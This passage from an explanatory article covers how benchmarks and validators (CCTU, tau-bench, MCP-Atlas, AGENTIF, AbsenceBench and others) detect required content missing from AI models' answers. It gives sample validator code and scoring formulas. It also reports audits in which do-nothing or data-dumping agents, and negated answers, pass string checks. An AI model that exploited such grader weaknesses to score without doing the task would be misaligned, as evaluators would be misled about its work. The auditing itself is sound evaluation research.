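Seven of the nine models had a higher perfect solve rate when they could reason before answering, but the gains ranged from only 0.17 points for OpenAI o3 to 4.83 points for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did worse with thinking. Claude's loss of 0.67 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.03 points across its three runs with thinking, so it could easily be chance. Kimi's loss of 3.00 points is harder to attribute to chance, because it exceeds the model's standard deviations of 1.65 points with thinking and 0.62 without.

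Ye and colleagues attribute both to overthinking. In the question about the European Parliament, Claude's first lookup failed in both modes because it left out the vehicle type. In non-thinking mode, Claude then added "combustion engine", changed nothing else and got the answer. In thinking mode, it added the vehicle type but also changed the subject from "vehicle sales", which was correct, to "emissions". It later corrected the subject but changed another correct value, so the lookup kept failing.

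Kimi had to find out where clashes between Palestinians and Israeli police took place on 5 April 2023. With thinking turned off, it searched for "Israel" and then "Palestine", and the second search gave the location. With thinking turned on, it guessed more specific places, Jerusalem and the West Bank, and used up its tool calls without finding anything.

Both models went wrong while gathering information, well before they wrote an answer. Thinking had an uneven effect on how well models followed the constraints. GPT-5.1, for example, kept to the limits on particular tools more often with thinking but exceeded the overall limit on tool calls much more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps a model plan its use of particular tools but also leads it to explore more. They don't describe any effect on content constraints, so it's unclear from the comparison whether a model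 that reasons for longer omits less of what its answer must contain.

### Size, scope and age of the results

Ye and colleagues name three limitations. Their 12 constraint types don't cover everything that real applications require, all the tasks come from one dataset, and there are only 200 of them. They defend the small number by pointing out that each task combines about seven constraint types and that they ran every test three times.

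Repeated runs measure only how much a model's results vary on the same tasks, not how well it would do on others. If the 200 tasks were a random sample, a perfect solve rate of 18.17% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than GPT-5.2's 1.67-point lead over GPT-5.1. Any rate for content constraints would be less certain, because only some of the tasks include them.

Later researchers have cited CCTU for how few tasks even the best model completed. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026) lists this result among several signs that models struggle with many requirements at once. Another is that image generators' scores fell from 83% to 8% as the number of concepts in a prompt rose from one to seven. CCTU is weaker evidence for this pattern than it looks, because Ye and colleagues don't report how the nine models did on the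 same tasks without the added constraints. The older FTRL scores suggest that the lookups account for much of the difficulty. Claude 4.0 Sonnet solved 36% of the single-hop questions without added constraints, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.67% of them with constraints added and thinking enabled.

The percentages describe the models of early 2026, and most of the companies behind the nine models have released newer ones since the test. A newer model might score much higher only because it is better at finding the right parameters, which wouldn't show that it leaves less out of its answers.

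## Detecting missing content with code

CCTU's ranking of errors depends on its validators, which take little compute to run and always return the same result for the same answer. But they cover only the cases their programmers anticipated, so they fail some complete answers and pass some incomplete ones.

### Keyword checks

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built an early benchmark called IFEval from such checks. They wanted to avoid human grading, which is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by language models, which may be biased or not capable enough. IFEval therefore contains only instructions that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times". It has 25 types of instruction and about 500 prompts, each with one or more instructions.

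The keyword check counts how often the keyword k occurs in the response y and compares the count with the required number n:

V(y) = 1 if count(k, y) ≥ n, and 0 otherwise

*AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, includes an example of the input to the IFEval validator. The prompt asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The validator receives the names of two checks, one for bullet points and one for word count, and their limits, 3 and 100. It returns true or false for each check. Its input doesn't mention stress, so a response on an unrelated topic would pass if it met both limits.

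Researchers usually report two scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that a model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. If a prompt contains two instructions and the response follows one, it scores 50% at the instruction level and 0% at the prompt level. Readers can learn which kind of requirement the model missed only from the instruction-level results.

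Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints used in tests and had difficulty with new ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint, each checked by its own function. It remained difficult even for models the researchers had trained specifically to follow precise instructions. The researchers acknowledge that many things users ask for have no easily verifiable answer, and that some of their own constraints may seem contrived. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) scores models on both benchmarks and adds a third test, graded by a language model, for instructions that code can't verify.

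Neither IFEval nor IFBench involves tools. Their prompts average 54 and 90 tokens respectively, according to Ye and colleagues, a small fraction of the length of CCTU's prompts. The prompt contains or describes everything that the validator checks for, so the two benchmarks can test literal elements but not informational ones. A high score shows that a model can mention a keyword three times when a short prompt asks for it, but is little evidence that the model would still include a price after ten tool calls.

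### How CCTU checks content

For most constraint types in CCTU, Qwen3-32B only had to fill in values, such as the minimum, maximum and unit of a length constraint. Format and content constraints vary too much for this, so the model wrote new Python functions for them.

Ye and colleagues specified the name validate_content for the function that checks content. It takes the final answer and returns a pass or a fail with a message in English. After a violation, the checking program sends this message back to the tested model, so the message has to be detailed enough for the model to correct its answer. If the function wrongly returns a fail, the model may change a correct answer, which can do more damage than a wrong score.

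The function receives only the answer, not the tool outputs. The instructions for writing it included the question and the constraints but no field for the expected results. This doesn't matter in the Liberty Bell task, because the function only has to look at the last character. In the task that asks for two country names, the function could check that the "countries" field contains two entries, but not that they are the right countries unless the constraint names them.

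The graduate students who reviewed the tasks also reviewed the validation code, and they revised it for 54 of the 200 tasks, or 27%. Of these, 19 needed one round of corrections and 35 needed two. Only 6 of the 44 revised task descriptions needed a second round. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher revision rate for code to their choice of model, which isn't designed specifically for programming. The 27% covers code for all kinds of constraint, and they give no separate figure for content.

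They describe two kinds of fault:

- **Overly strict criteria.** One task required an answer in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The function demanded a heading, a list and emphasised text all at once. The reviewers changed it to accept any one of these.
- **Redundant checks.** Another function was supposed to check only that the answer was a valid JSON object, but it also rejected answers with fewer than 10 or more than 30 words. A separate validator already checked the length, so the same mistake would have counted twice. The reviewers removed the word count.

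Both examples come from format validators, but the same faults in content validators would affect the finding that content errors are the most common kind in final answers. For example, a content function that also tested for valid JSON would record a content violation for every formatting mistake. Both faults make a validator too strict. Ye and colleagues describe no validator that accepted answers it should have rejected, although such faults are easier to overlook because people have no reason to recheck an answer that passes.

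### A validator for the wattage answer

The function below is invented, but it has the same form as CCTU's content validators. It checks for the four required elements in the wattage example.

```python
def validate_content(response):
    required = ["9,700 W", "5,000 W", "14,700 W", "REF-204"]
    missing = [item for item in required if item not in response]
    if missing:
        return False, "Missing: " + "; ".join(missing)
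    return True, "All required elements found."
```

The second line lists the required strings, and the third collects those that don't occur in the answer. If none are missing, the answer passes. Otherwise it fails, and the message lists the missing strings.

Running the function by hand on four answers gives these results:

| Answer | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W and the Bosch range 5,000 W, 14,700 W in total (REF-204)." | Pass | Yes |
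| "The GE cooktop draws 9.7 kW and the Bosch range 5,000 W, 14,700 W in total (REF-204)." | Fail: "Missing: 9,700 W" | No, because 9.7 kW is the same wattage |
| "The GE cooktop draws 5,000 W and the Bosch range 9,700 W, 14,700 W in total (REF-204)." | Pass | No, because the answer swaps the two wattages |
| Both tool outputs in full, followed by "14,700 W, REF-204" | Pass | Only in the sense that nothing is missing |

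The programmer could fix the second result by adding "9.7 kW" to the list of accepted forms, but the model might also write "9700 watts" or "9.7 kilowatts". It's safer to convert every wattage in the answer to the same unit before comparing.

Converting units doesn't help with the third answer. The function looks for each string anywhere in the text, so it can't connect a wattage to an appliance. The swap is an accuracy error, not an omission, but the function doesn't consistently distinguish the two. If the model wrote 500 W for the range, the function would report "5,000 W" as missing, although the answer gives a wattage for the range.

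The fourth answer passes only because of its last few words. The tool outputs on their own would fail, since neither contains the total or the reference code. Pasting in the tool outputs works for values that a tool returned word for word, but not for values that the model has to calculate or copy from its instructions. A length limit would also catch the pasted records if they exceed it.

A string search can also find a match by accident. Suppose the model writes "The two appliances draw about 15,000 W together." The characters "5,000 W" occur inside "15,000 W", so the function would count the range's wattage as present, although the answer never mentions it. The programmer can prevent this by rejecting any match that comes directly after another digit.

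Most of these problems disappear if the request asks for a JSON object with separate fields for the cooktop, the range, the total and the code, and specifies watts as the unit. The validator can then compare each field with its expected value. This works only if the user, or a program acting for the user, can use JSON.

### Required information in τ-bench

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, uses a string search to check informational elements. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the tested model answers with the help of database tools and a written company policy. The score for a conversation is:

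r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the database ends up in the correct state and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model's messages contain the information the task requires and 0 otherwise. A model that makes the right booking but leaves out the price the customer asked for therefore scores 0 for the whole conversation.

If O is the set of required strings, the second factor can be written as a product:

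r_output = Π 1[o occurs in the messages], taken over every o in O

A single missing string makes the product 0. If a task requires no strings, O is empty and the product is 1 by convention, so a model that writes nothing passes this part of the test.

τ-bench could specify prices and flight times in advance because it also controls the database. CCTU's content functions don't have that advantage. The τ-bench check also covers all of the model's messages, so a price given early in the conversation counts as present even if the last message omits it.

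*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with a telecoms domain in which the customer also has to take steps, such as turning off a phone's airplane mode. It kept the original database and communication checks and added other criteria, including natural-language statements such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Each task uses only some of these criteria. The telecoms tasks check only the final state, such as whether the phone has service, and not the content of replies. Leaving out information therefore does not lower a model's score on these tasks unless it prevents the customer from fixing the problem.

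A tested model can fail a communication check because the simulated customer made an error, such as not asking for a price that the model was supposed to state. Barres and colleagues put the simulated customer's error rate in τ-bench's retail domain at 40%, with critical errors at 12%. In their telecoms domain, where the simulation is more tightly controlled, the figures were 16% and 6%.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) measures the two parts of the score separately, with a "communicate rate" for information and a "DB rate" for the database. Separate measures are more useful for finding dropped content than the product of the two parts, because a product of 0 doesn't show which part failed.

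### What trivial agents score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with two agents that made no attempt to help the customer. One ended each task without doing anything, and the other output all the data.

| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

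On the airline tasks, both did better than an agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%.

The do-nothing agent gets its 38% score from tasks where the model should refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and these tasks list no required information, so both factors are 1 for an agent that does nothing. An agent that explains why the ticket is non-refundable gets the same score as one that never replies to the customer. The 38% mainly reflects a problem with tasks that require no content, rather than with the string search.

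The second agent tests the string search more directly. Outputting all the data let it pass one more of the 50 airline tasks (2 percentage points) and about four more of the 115 retail tasks (3.6 points). The gain is small because this agent never changes the database, so it can pass a task only if no change is needed and the required string occurs in the data. An ordinary model that writes long replies probably gains little from this weakness, but on the affected tasks the check can't distinguish an answer from a data dump.

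Zhu and colleagues also assessed τ-bench against a checklist for string searches. They approved of its short required strings, which allow for different wording and extra words, but found no protection against negation, listing every possible answer, or guessing. For example, "the fare is not $120" would pass a search for "$120". Some required strings are as short as "4", which almost any long reply with numbers in it will contain. Using shorter strings therefore means that fewer good answers fail but more bad ones pass. WebArena, a benchmark for using websites, has a similar weakness because its string search ignores irrelevant material around the expected text.

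Later researchers kept the string check without repairing it. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained voice assistants on τ²-bench tasks. They ran the benchmark's evaluator unchanged in August 2026, so replies still had to contain every listed string, such as a confirmation number.

It is less certain whether an agent can still score by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues limit their findings to the version they audited, and τ²-bench tasks can include extra criteria that a silent agent would fail. But in February 2026, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* still defined success on the airline and retail tasks by the database and communication checks alone. Under that definition, a silent agent passes any task that needs no database change and lists no required information. The telecoms tasks don't have this problem. Barres and colleagues verified that each one remains unsolved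 until every step of the solution is complete.

### Required judgements and incomplete lists

A required element can also be a judgement, which is harder to detect by matching a string. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. One of them, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. In its task about buying equipment, the model has to tell each manager the total cost and whether the budget covers it.

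Xiao and Cai wrote replies themselves and ran them through the official scoring program. Replies with the expected totals received full marks even if they left out the judgement about the budget or stated the opposite of the correct one. Changing one of the totals lost marks, so the program checked the figures but not the judgement, which a manager would need to decide whether to buy the equipment.

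A model that looked up both the costs and the budgets but left out the judgement would have made a response-content error. Because Xiao and Cai constructed the replies, their test shows that the scoring program misses this error but doesn't measure how often models make it.

Another task in the same benchmark requires password records for several users. The scoring program counts the records that match, but doesn't check that they belong to different users. A file that repeats one valid record can therefore pass while leaving out the other users. A validator for a list has to check for each required entry, not just count the entries.

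The audit also found a program that failed to recognise content that was present. In a set of tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, the scoring program deletes decimal points before it reads an amount. It then accepts the amount p if it is close enough to the reference r:

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

For a reference of $259,487, a model answered $259,487.13. The program removed the decimal point, read the answer as 25,948,713, about 100 times too large, and rejected it. It would accept $2,594.87, which becomes 259,487 without the decimal point. The formula also could not mark any answer correct when the reference was zero.

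Xiao and Cai rescored three recent models' unchanged answers to 96 questions. The original program had accepted 8 or 9 answers from each model. Changing the program to keep the decimal point raised the number accepted to between 83 and 87, and accepting an exact zero added four more for each model. Anyone who relied on the original scores would have concluded that the models almost never gave the required amount.

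Missing content can also go uncounted when a program calculates an average. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves a question out of the average if the results file has no answer for it. Google's Gemma 4 31B had no entry for 53 of 285 questions and scored 58.02%. When Xiao and Cai counted the missing entries as zero, its score fell to 47.23%. Coverage would be misleading in the same way if the program left out missing elements instead of counting them as zero.

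### Which elements code can check reliably

Code is most reliable at detecting content with fixed wording, such as the reference number REF-204 or a set disclaimer. Its mistakes there come mostly from formatting differences, such as a line break in the middle of a disclaimer or an unusual hyphen in a reference number. The programmer can remove these differences before comparing the text.

Code can also check for a single informational value, such as a price or a wattage, if the correct value is known, the request specifies the unit, and the answer has a separate field for the value. If the value is in ordinary prose instead, a search might find the number attached to the wrong thing, or may miss it because the model wrote it differently.

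Code can check a judgement if the request limits the possible answers. The budget task could require a field called "budget_sufficient" with the value "yes" or "no" for each manager, and a program could then detect a missing or reversed judgement. The program couldn't reliably check a free-text explanation of why the budget is too small, or why a ticket is non-refundable, because there are too many ways to write a good one.

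A model can only drop content that it could have supplied, so a correct report that something is missing isn't enough to show that the model dropped it. For values that a tool returns, a program can check whether the model had them by running the same search on the tool outputs. If "9,700 W" appears there but not in the final answer, the model probably dropped it, unless the answer states the wattage in another form. For the total of 14,700 W, the program has to check that the tool outputs include both individual wattages.

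A validator needs its own tests before anyone relies on its results. The two audits suggest that a practical set would include an empty answer, a dump of all the data, and copies of a good answer that each lack one required element. Complete answers in several wordings would show whether the validator is too strict. If it still can't separate good answers from bad ones, the required element probably depends on meaning, and a human reader or a model judge has to check it.

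## Detecting missing content with model judges

A string search often misses informational elements that are present in a summary, because their wording can differ from the search string. A model judge can compare meanings, so it can accept a paraphrase or detect that an answer has swapped two appliances' wattages. However, its verdict depends on its instructions, the material it receives and how well it detects omissions.

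### Claims and coverage in MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that use real services such as web search, maps and databases. The benchmark is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Each task gives the model 6 to 37 tools, and the model needs 2 to 8 of them.

The grading has four steps:

1. Experts write the task and a list of *claims*, the facts that a correct answer should contain. Software proposes some of the claims, and people review them. A task has 4.7 claims on average.
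2. A model judge reads one claim and the final answer. It marks the claim as fulfilled (1 point), partially fulfilled (0.5) or not fulfilled (0), and gives a reason.
3. A program averages the points to get the task's coverage.
4. The answer passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

If a task has m claims and claim j earns s(j) points, the third step is:

coverage = (1/m) Σ s(j)

The judge handles each claim in a separate call. It normally accepts a number within 5% of the one in the claim, and a percentage within one percentage point. For the total of 14,700 W in the wattage example, it would accept anything from 13,965 W to 15,435 W, including "about 15 kW". It should also treat "half" and "50%" as the same value.

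The judge receives neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, so it can establish that a fact is missing from the answer, but not whether the model ever had it. A wrong figure outside the 5% range can also lower the score as much as a missing one.

### Claims that nobody asked for

A claim in the reference list isn't necessarily a required element. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. The user also asks for the start date and locality of the company's own advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The list has five claims:

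- the paper's title
- its abstract
- the fact that three campaigns tie for first place, each with an engagement rate of 15%
- the three start dates
- the three localities

Suppose an answer gives the abstract and reports the tie, the dates and the localities, but omits the title and the 15% rate, which the user never asked for. If the judge marks the first claim as not fulfilled and the third as partially fulfilled, coverage is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.7, and the answer fails even though it contains everything the user requested.

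Suppose another answer includes the title and the rate but omits the localities. Its coverage is 4/5 = 0.8, so it passes even though the user explicitly asked for the localities. A benchmark meant to count response-content errors would have to mark which claims the request requires.

### Coverage against all-or-nothing scoring

Treating each of the four required elements in the wattage example as a claim gives these scores:

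| Answer contains | Coverage | Passes at 0.75? | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| All three wattages, but no code | 0.75 | Yes | 0 |
| All four elements | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Coverage is more informative for improving a model because it distinguishes an answer missing one element from an answer missing three. All-or-nothing scoring is better suited to a program that files each answer under its reference code, because that program can't use either of the first two answers in the table.

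With a pass mark of 0.75, an answer can pass with one claim missing if the task has at least four claims, and with two missing if it has eight. Bandi and colleagues also report pass rates at a stricter mark of 0.90. GPT-5.5 passed 75.3% of the tasks at 0.75 but only 56.4% at 0.90. So in nearly a fifth of all tasks, its answer passed at 0.75 even though at least one claim was missing, incomplete or wrong. The pass rate of the best model, Meta's Muse Spark, fell from 82.2% to 71.2%.

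### Failures and scores on MCP-Atlas

When an answer scored below 0.75, a model judge also examined the whole session and chose a main cause from 11 categories. It attributed 36.7% of roughly 6,900 failures to errors in tool use, such as wrong parameters or a missing tool call. The other 63.3% were what Bandi and colleagues call cognitive failures. The largest cognitive categories were early termination (18.7% of all failures), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and faulty synthesis (12.0%), where the model had the right tool outputs but combined or interpreted them incorrectly.

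None of the 11 categories specifically covers content that the model had and left out. The judge might file such an omission under faulty synthesis or under misunderstanding, which includes missing a key requirement in the prompt. Early termination covers a different case, in which the model finds half of a two-part answer and stops before retrieving the other half. The analysis also excludes omissions in answers that passed.

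Newer models stopped early much less often, but a larger share of their failures came from faulty synthesis:

| Model | Pass rate | Early termination, share of failures | Faulty synthesis, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 3.6% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 36.3% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 3.8% | 25.0% |

Failures from faulty synthesis rose in number as well as in share. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 232 tasks, about 20 of them through faulty synthesis, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed 209, about 52 of them for that reason. Models that gather more of the evidence have more chances to make mistakes when they report it, although the category also includes errors such as averaging the wrong column.

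Each model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points across three judges. The rankings changed little, but judges that agree can still overlook the same omissions. Bandi and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the judges.

An earlier summary, Scale AI's *MCP-Atlas*, put the best pass rates above 50%. By June 2026, the top score on the company's leaderboard, *Key Metrics at a Glance*, was 83.6%. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Scale AI changed the judge in April 2026 and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It rescored every model on the leaderboard under the new rules.

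In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on MCP-Atlas with a different judge. They count a task as passed only if the answer covers every claim, but report average coverage, which was 83.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two models that appear in both studies scored about four points lower in *XYEval*. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 83.9% to 79.6%, and GPT-5.5 from 82.1% to 77.8%. Differences of this size between studies may therefore come from the judge or the test setup.

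Wu and colleagues then added a plausible but misleading suggestion to each request, such as the name of the wrong tool. Coverage fell to 61.8% for GPT-5.5 and 75.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The list of claims stayed the same, so the drop mostly reflects how the models carried out the task. The suggestions caused lookups to fail, and a judge that sees only the final answer can't tell those failures from content that the model found but left out.

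### Instructions that decide whether an omission counts

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, start from the instructions rather than from a reference answer. They collected 707 instructions for 50 applications, with an average length of 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. Each constraint gets one of three kinds of check:

- **Code**, for example to look for a keyword.
- **A model judge**, which answers a yes/no question about the response.
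- **Both**, in which case a model extracts the relevant passage and code checks it. If an abstract must have at least 100 words, the model finds the abstract and the code counts its words.

The combined check would solve two problems with the string search for the wattages. A model could extract the answer's figure for the cooktop, and code could convert it to watts and compare it with 9,700. The check would then accept 9.7 kW and reject an answer that swaps the two appliances' wattages. If the model found no figure for the cooktop, the code could record an omission instead of an inaccuracy.

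One of the sample constraints requires an answer to include an event's time, location and key figures. If a single yes/no question covers all three, the judge gives the same "no" whether one is missing or all of them are. Three separate questions would show which are missing and give partial credit for any that are present, so how a requirement is divided affects the score. Because the judge answers from the response alone, it can detect that a date is missing but may be unable to check whether a stated date is correct.

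Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the individual constraints but followed every constraint in only 26.9% of the instructions. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The constraints also cover tone, format and tool use as well as content, so the scores aren't omission rates.

*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses far more lenient judging instructions. The benchmark has 600 requests and 188 tools. Its judge, o3-mini, compares each answer with the request and a reference answer, then passes or fails it. For requests with several parts, the judge is prompted to check that the answer covers the main components, but not to require "every sub-detail". Under the same prompt, an answer that gives the time should not fail because it omits the date, and one of the "golden rules" is that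 giving the core answer matters more than completeness.

Reference answers often include details that the user didn't request, and these rules are meant to stop the judge from penalising a good short answer for leaving them out, as in the Castleman example. But the prompt has no separate rule for details that the user did request, so the judge has to decide whether each one is a main component or a sub-detail.

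In a hypothetical comparison where each benchmark lists the same four elements, the short wattage answer would get different results under the three methods.

| Method | Likely result for "The two appliances draw 14,700 W together" |
|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Fail, with coverage of 0.25 |
| AGENTIF | One of four constraints satisfied, so the instruction as a whole fails |
| MCP-AgentBench | Pass, because the total answers the main question |

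MCP-AgentBench's judge receives only the user's request, the reference and the answer, so it also could not detect that the code was required if the rule were in the system prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared the judge with three human experts on 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 55 of them (91.67%), and Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.734. This is good evidence that the judge applies a standard much like the experts'. It doesn't establish that the judge detects omissions, because the experts may also have accepted answers with missing details. The researchers list omitted key information as one of four recurring errors but don't report how often it occurred, and a count based on the answers this judge failed would leave out every omission in the answers it passed.

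### Unanswered requests and replies that are hard to interpret

An agent's reply can also fail the user by stating the result in terms the user has never seen. Jiang and colleagues measured both problems in October 2026. Eight models each worked on four research and business projects, such as setting the price of a subscription, for a scripted requester who sent 15 messages per project, which produced 480 replies.

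A *reader model*, Gemini 3 Flash, took the requester's position. It saw only what the requester had seen, and worked in two steps:

1. It listed the questions that the requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as what an abbreviation means. It also copied the sentence that best answered the latest request, or wrote "NONE" if there wasn't one.
2. It looked for the answer to each question in the reply and in what the requester had already seen, and had to quote the passage. A question without a quoted answer marked an information gap.

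Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed because they had at least one of three faults: 222 had an information gap, 73 didn't answer the request and 17 were in the wrong language.

Only the 73 replies that left the request unanswered, 15% of the total, resemble response-content errors. Most of the other failed replies contain the result but are hard to interpret. In one, Claude Opus 5 cited a paper as "R07", the code its literature search had returned for it. The reply reported the findings, but the requester couldn't tell which paper "R07" was.

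The models also rank differently on the two measures. The number of unanswered requests given below is calculated from the percentages Jiang and colleagues report for each model family.

| Model or family | Replies | Failed for any reason | Didn't answer the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 49 (82%) | 9 (15%) |
| Two DeepSeek models | 120 | 69 (58%) | 19 (16%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 60 | 32 (53%) | 14 (23%) |
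| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 (52%) | 11 (18%) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60 | 30 (50%) | 7 (12%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60 | 29 (48%) | 6 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 18 (30%) | 7 (12%) |

Claude Opus 5 had by far the highest failure rate but left an average share of requests unanswered. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate but left about as many requests unanswered as Qwen3.6 Plus.

Replies after three or more rounds of tool calls failed 70% of the time, compared with 40% after one or two rounds and 48% after none. The 70% covers every kind of failure, so it doesn't show that models drop required content more often after many rounds. The two models with the highest failure rates also used the most tool calls, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, six of the eight models failed more often after three or more rounds than after none.

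To validate the reader, five people labelled 300 replies. The reader agreed with the majority on 82% of them (κ = 0.60). When each annotator was compared with the majority of the other four, κ was between 0.57 and 0.68. The reader failed 171 of the 191 replies that the majority failed, but also 34 of the 109 that the majority passed. On the narrower question of whether a reply stated a result, it matched the majority on 290 of the 300 replies. Raw agreement can look high when most replies do state a result, and the researchers don't give a chance-corrected figure here.

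The reader passes a reply if at least one sentence answers the latest message. If a user asks for a price and a delivery date, a reply that gives only the price can pass. The reader also isn't given the tool outputs, so it can't determine whether the model had the missing answer. The count of 73 unanswered requests therefore excludes many partial omissions and may include cases where the model had nothing to report.

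A separate *checker model* compares the reply with the agent's work record, including the tool outputs, and lists factual errors and omissions. Its prompt defines an omission as a key result that the user needed but the reply leaves out. In 256 replies written without special instructions, it found an average of 0.73 errors and 0.68 omissions per reply. Jiang and colleagues use these counts to compare ways of writing and rewriting replies.

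The checker can establish that the agent had a result, but its criterion, "needed", is broader than "explicitly requested". The reader tests whether the answer meets an explicit request, without information about which results were available. A judge that combined the two tests would come closer to the definition of a response-content error. It would receive the required elements, the tool outputs and the answer, and check each element against the outputs and the answer. The researchers do not report comparing the checker's judgments with people's, so its count of omissions is less certain than the reader's verdicts.

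### How well models notice what is absent

Doubts about whether models can detect errors go back to at least 2024, when Kamoi and colleagues published ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes in models' answers. They found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 caught only a small share of the mistakes and did much worse than people.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) specifically tested whether models can detect omissions. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to program code). Each model received the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines. For example, the shortened version of the sequence 117, 121, 125, 129 might lack 121.

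The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of listed lines that were really missing, with recall R, the share of missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model can't get a high score by copying out the whole original, because its precision would be low. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. Results depended heavily on the material, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring 96.0% on number sequences but 40.0% on pull requests. When three models had to find inserted lines instead of missing ones, they scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests.

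Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to each other, has nothing to act on where text is missing. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation, but the markers also show where the gaps are, which would help even if the explanation were wrong. The scores are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be much better at comparing two texts line by line.

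Judging a summary is harder, because the wording changes and many omissions are legitimate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a good note and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

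Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs and measured how often each gave the flawed copy of a note a lower score than the good one, where chance would be 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. When judges scored a single note, as they would in practice, no design reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than perfect ones. Changing the prompt's wording or combining several judges' votes made the judges stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at finding omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

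Dividing the task into smaller questions helped. The judge first listed the facts established in the consultation, then checked whether the note contained each one. A version that used separate calls detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the good ones. A single prompt with the same procedure detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions and failed when another part of the note restated the removed fact.

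*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in its source by changing the source. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, its best method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that only reads the texts scored 0.640. Correcting for harmless changes in wording lowered the source-changing method's scores to between 0.591 and 0.624.

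The medical results support MCP-Atlas's method of having the judge look for one named claim at a time. They also give reason for caution about Jiang and colleagues' checker, because its prompt is an open question about what the reply leaves out. Required elements are easier to check than the facts in a consultation because they are already named in the request, so nobody has to work out first which omissions matter.

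Someone still has to turn the request into a complete list, and a model may be a poor reviewer of that list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models could find gaps in sets of acceptable answers. When two members of a set were missing, the reviewing models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time. When nothing was missing, they proposed about 1.1 additions per set. If a checklist for the wattage task left out REF-204, a judge using it could give full marks to an answer without the code.

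## Why required content gets lost in the summary

Language models can easily include a word that the prompt asks for. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, included required keywords 98% of the time when the prompt gave no other instruction. If a newer model leaves REF-204 out of its answer about the two appliances, something about the task must have made this easy step unreliable.

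A task with tools usually has more requirements and far more text than a one-line prompt. The model also has to extract data from records, and it often reasons or condenses its notes as it works. Researchers have studied these differences mainly in tests without tools. The results can make an explanation more or less plausible, but the tests rarely measure dropped content directly.

### Many requirements at once

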